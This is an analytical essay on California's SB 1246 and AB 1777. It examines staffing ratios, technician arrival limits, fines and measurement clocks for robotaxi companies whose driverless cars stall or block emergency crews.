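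The committee cites research on the ratio. Bogg and Birrell found in an experiment that people who monitored automated vehicles remotely did best with five vehicles each and could cope with brief surges of up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and intervene unnecessarily. If this applied to robotaxis, the original ratio of one person to three vehicles would have been both worse and more expensive than one to five.

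But the experiment was on people who watch vehicles continuously. Waymo's remote assistants answer requests instead, so the result is of little use for deciding how many of them the company needs. The one-to-five ratio would have required 600 people on duty for Waymo's whole fleet of about 3,000, instead of about 70. The committee was probably right to drop it, if only because a fixed ratio doesn't account for demand.

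### Geography, traffic and demand

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made three main objections to the March version in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). It argued that the 10-minute limit ignored geography and traffic, that the ratio was not tied to measures such as requests per trip or per mile, and that the legislature should first see how AB 1777 worked. It wanted performance-based rules instead of "arbitrary" prescriptions.

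That argument is much stronger against the ratio than against the arrival time. A ratio dictates how a company staffs its operations regardless of the results, while an arrival time sets a result that the company can achieve with its own staff, a tow company or vehicles that rarely stall. The objection to 10 minutes is that the limit was too short for some places.

The time limit was clearly too short for some highways. A coalition of companies and industry groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that California has stretches of more than 60 miles between exits, citing exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40. California numbers its exits by mile, so the distance between those two seems to be about 28 miles. Even so, a technician driving at 65 miles per hour would need about 26 minutes to cover it.

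The coalition's other example is weaker. It argued that a technician should not have to arrive faster than the average Los Angeles commute of nearly 32 minutes. A commute depends on where a person lives and works, but a company can choose where its technicians wait. Fire departments in cities with long commutes build more stations so that crews can still arrive quickly.

As a rough calculation, suppose a technician takes two minutes to set off, then averages 20 miles per hour in a straight line. Within 10 minutes they can reach anywhere up to 2.7 miles away, an area of about 22 square miles. Within 20 minutes they can reach anywhere up to 6 miles away, an area of about 113 square miles, or five times as much. San Francisco is about seven miles square, so it would need roughly four bases to meet the 10-minute limit and one to meet the 20-minute limit.

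At $40 an hour, keeping one technician on duty around the clock would cost about $350,000 a year, and keeping four would cost $1.4 million. Spread over the 829 cars that Waymo had in the affected part of San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut, that is about $1,700 per car per year. Real streets are less direct, and one technician per base could not handle two incidents at once. Still, 10 minutes seems to have been demanding but possible in a dense city on an ordinary day. The legislature could have kept a fixed time limit for cities and set a longer one for highways.

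Responders had good reason to want somebody on the scene. California Professional Firefighters, a union body, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that driverless vehicles had interfered with fire or medical scenes more than 70 times in San Francisco in 2023. Cars had parked on fire hoses and blocked ambulances. Each time a crew has to deal with a car, it has fewer people for the emergency. Cities also raised the issue of cost, and Conklin wrote that the bill would keep taxpayers from paying to move stalled vehicles.

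The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which sponsored the bill, argued that the power cut showed that existing rules were inadequate. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the union also argued that driverless vehicles replace American workers, so the new jobs they create should be in the United States. A staffing ratio serves that goal of domestic jobs whether or not it improves safety. A required arrival time is easier to defend on safety grounds alone, because a stalled car blocks the road until someone moves it.

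The industry's request to wait was reasonable for the 30-second limit, which had not yet taken effect when the committees met. It was much less persuasive for arrival times, because AB 1777 did not set any and waiting would have produced no evidence about them.

### What each clock measures

The final version of SB 1246 adds to AB 1777's limits, mostly from July 1, 2028. Together, the two acts use seven clocks.

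| Limit | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Type of limit | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, telephone | An official calls | A remote operator picks up | Maximum | The company |
| 30 seconds, voice device | An official makes a request at the vehicle | The official reaches an operator | Maximum | The company |
| 2 minutes, emergency zone | The company receives the message | It directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | Maximum | The company |
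| 2 minutes, acknowledgement (2028) | The company receives the message | It confirms receipt to the official | Maximum | The official can check |
| "Immediately", dispatch (2028) | The company receives notice of an incident or a request | A technician sets out | No number | The company, with quarterly reports |
| Arrival (2028) | An official or a 911 center requests a technician | The technician is at the scene | DMV guideline, not yet set | The company, with quarterly reports |
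| 30 minutes, obstruction (2028) | An official requests a technician | The vehicle no longer obstructs emergency work | Threshold for a fine | A court, if a city or county sues |

A company can meet the duty to dispatch immediately by sending a technician at once from a depot 40 miles away, even if the car blocks a junction for an hour. The arrival guidelines are meant to address this, but the act sets no fine for missing them, and they cover only requests from officials and 911 centers. A company that learns of a stalled car from its own software must dispatch someone, but without such a request no arrival guideline applies.

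Rules about who may act as a technician can also affect how soon one arrives. An earlier version of the bill required any outside contractor to employ at least 50 technicians. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) calls this "seemingly arbitrary" and points out that a smaller tow company might be closer to the vehicle. The final act partly fixes the problem by letting a contractor with fewer than 50 technicians qualify if it uses a tow operator that already has an arrangement with the police or a transport agency.

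The DMV can set different arrival times for different circumstances. It has to consider whether the area is urban or rural, how serious the incident is, the type of road, and the size of the company's local fleet. This answers the geography objection reasonably well. The department must also consider whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once, which matters more than travel time when many cars need help. Waymo had to retrieve 64 cars after the power cut. Ten technicians who each needed half an hour per car would take three hours to finish 60 of them, and the other four would wait that long before anyone started on them.

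The guidelines are due by July 1, 2028, the same day the duty to keep records of technicians' response times begins, so the DMV has to decide what is reasonable before the act produces any data. Little was public when the bill was before the Senate. According to the Senate floor analysis, Waymo had not made clear how many technicians it had, how quickly they arrived on average, or whether it employed them directly. The DMV's own rules already require companies to report immobilized vehicles, and it can request more information about particular incidents. It would be sensible for the DMV to collect a year of arrival times this way before choosing any numbers.

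### The thirty-minute fine

From July 2028, a court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The time counts until the vehicle stops obstructing the work, even if a technician arrives sooner. This is a good feature, because a technician may be unable to move the vehicle. However, a company that does nothing also avoids the fine if firefighters push the vehicle aside after 28 minutes.

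The starting point is less satisfactory, because the 30 minutes run from the request for a technician, not from when the car blocks the way. Suppose a stalled car blocks a fire engine at 5:00 pm. The crew calls the company at 5:02, and an operator answers promptly but fails to move the car. The crew asks for a technician at 5:10. The company faces a fine only if the car is still in the way after 5:40, when the engine has been stuck for 40 minutes. In Redwood City, the officer moved the car in about 30 minutes, so there might have been no fine under the new act.

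Time on hold could further delay the start of the clock. If a dispatcher waits 50 minutes before reaching someone and asking for a technician, the company can argue that nobody made a request until minute 50. The act doesn't specify whether an attempt to call counts. A court might decide that it does, since AB 1777 requires the company to answer within 30 seconds, but a clearer law would have started the clock when the official first tried to call. Until this is settled, dispatchers have good reason to request a technician at the start of every call and cancel if the car moves.

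Thirty minutes is also far too long to protect a patient. Someone in cardiac arrest loses roughly a tenth of their chance of survival with each minute without treatment. The thirty-minute limit makes more sense as the point at which a delay becomes hard to excuse. Emergency crews still need a way to get around the vehicle quickly or move it themselves.

The fine is probably too small to determine how many technicians a company hires. At $40 an hour, staffing one post around the clock for a year costs as much as 35 maximum fines. A city also has to go to court to collect a fine, and the court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was isolated. The court may also consider causes beyond the company's control, which could well include a citywide power cut. If all 64 cars that Waymo retrieved in December 2025 had met the conditions for a fine, which they almost certainly did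 not, the total would have been at most $640,000.

Companies face a separate fine of up to $5,000 each time they fail to dispatch a technician or to notify cities of a fleetwide failure. They must give that notice immediately, with the location and status of the affected vehicles. A fleetwide failure is one that immobilizes, or is likely to immobilize, a "substantial number" of a company's vehicles in one area. Earlier wording covered any event that could affect several vehicles, and the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance worried that officials would receive too many minor alerts. The new wording avoids this problem, but a company could lose time deciding whether 20 stalled cars count as a substantial number.

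The DMV's powers over permits are a much stronger threat than fines. Before April 2026, it could punish violations of its rules only by suspending or revoking a permit, which was too drastic for most failures. Now it can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle under certain conditions. Losing a hundred cars for a month would cost a large robotaxi company far more than a few fines. The department could use late arrivals as evidence that a company has grown faster than its ability to rescue its vehicles.

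### Choosing the clock and the percentile

The abandoned rule of 20 minutes in 90% of cases had one advantage over a strict maximum, because it allowed for delays such as a closed bridge or an unusual traffic jam. But, like a percentage target for answering calls, it could hide a disastrous night. A company with 1,000 callouts a year could be hours late for all 64 callouts on one night and still report 93.6% of arrivals on time.

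A percentile can also hide slow responses in some areas. If most callouts are in central San Francisco, a company could meet the target while hardly ever reaching a suburb on time. The percentile should therefore apply to each area separately, and the rule should specify the period it covers.

Emergency services have dealt with similar problems by setting more than one target. In 2017, England adopted a standard under which ambulances should reach the most urgent patients in 7 minutes on average and in 15 minutes at least 90% of the time. The second target prevents a service from offsetting many very slow trips with fast ones. A technician standard could add a third number, a time after which the company must explain each case individually. In a city, the standard might require arrival within 20 minutes in 90% of cases and an explanation for any arrival that takes more than 45. These figures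 are illustrative, and the DMV should replace them once it has measured actual arrival times.

Ideally, the response time for an obstruction would run from when the vehicle stops in the way until the road is clear, because the people behind it wait that whole time. The vehicle's log can record when it stopped. The March version of SB 1246 came close to this, since its five-minute and 30-minute limits began when the obstruction was "detected". But a car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance behind it. The limits should therefore start when the vehicle logs the stop or when someone first calls about it, whichever is earlier.

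This clock would sometimes count delays that the company did not cause. After a crash, for instance, police may want the car left in place while they take photographs. The rule could exclude any period when an official has asked for the vehicle to stay. It should not exclude time that technicians spend in traffic, because the company chose where to station them and how many cars to run.

Recording separately when an operator answers, when a technician is dispatched, when the technician arrives and when the road is cleared would also show what needs fixing. If operators answer in 10 seconds but technicians take an hour to arrive, the company needs more bases. If technicians arrive in 12 minutes but need 40 more to move the car, it needs a better manual override. SB 1246 requires the DMV to publish summary statistics for each company every quarter, but lets the department choose which ones.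 A fire chief would learn much more from the median, the 90th percentile and the longest delay than from an average, especially if the DMV also published the number of requests. The city's dispatch records can provide an independent check, because they show when the crew first called and when it reported the road clear.
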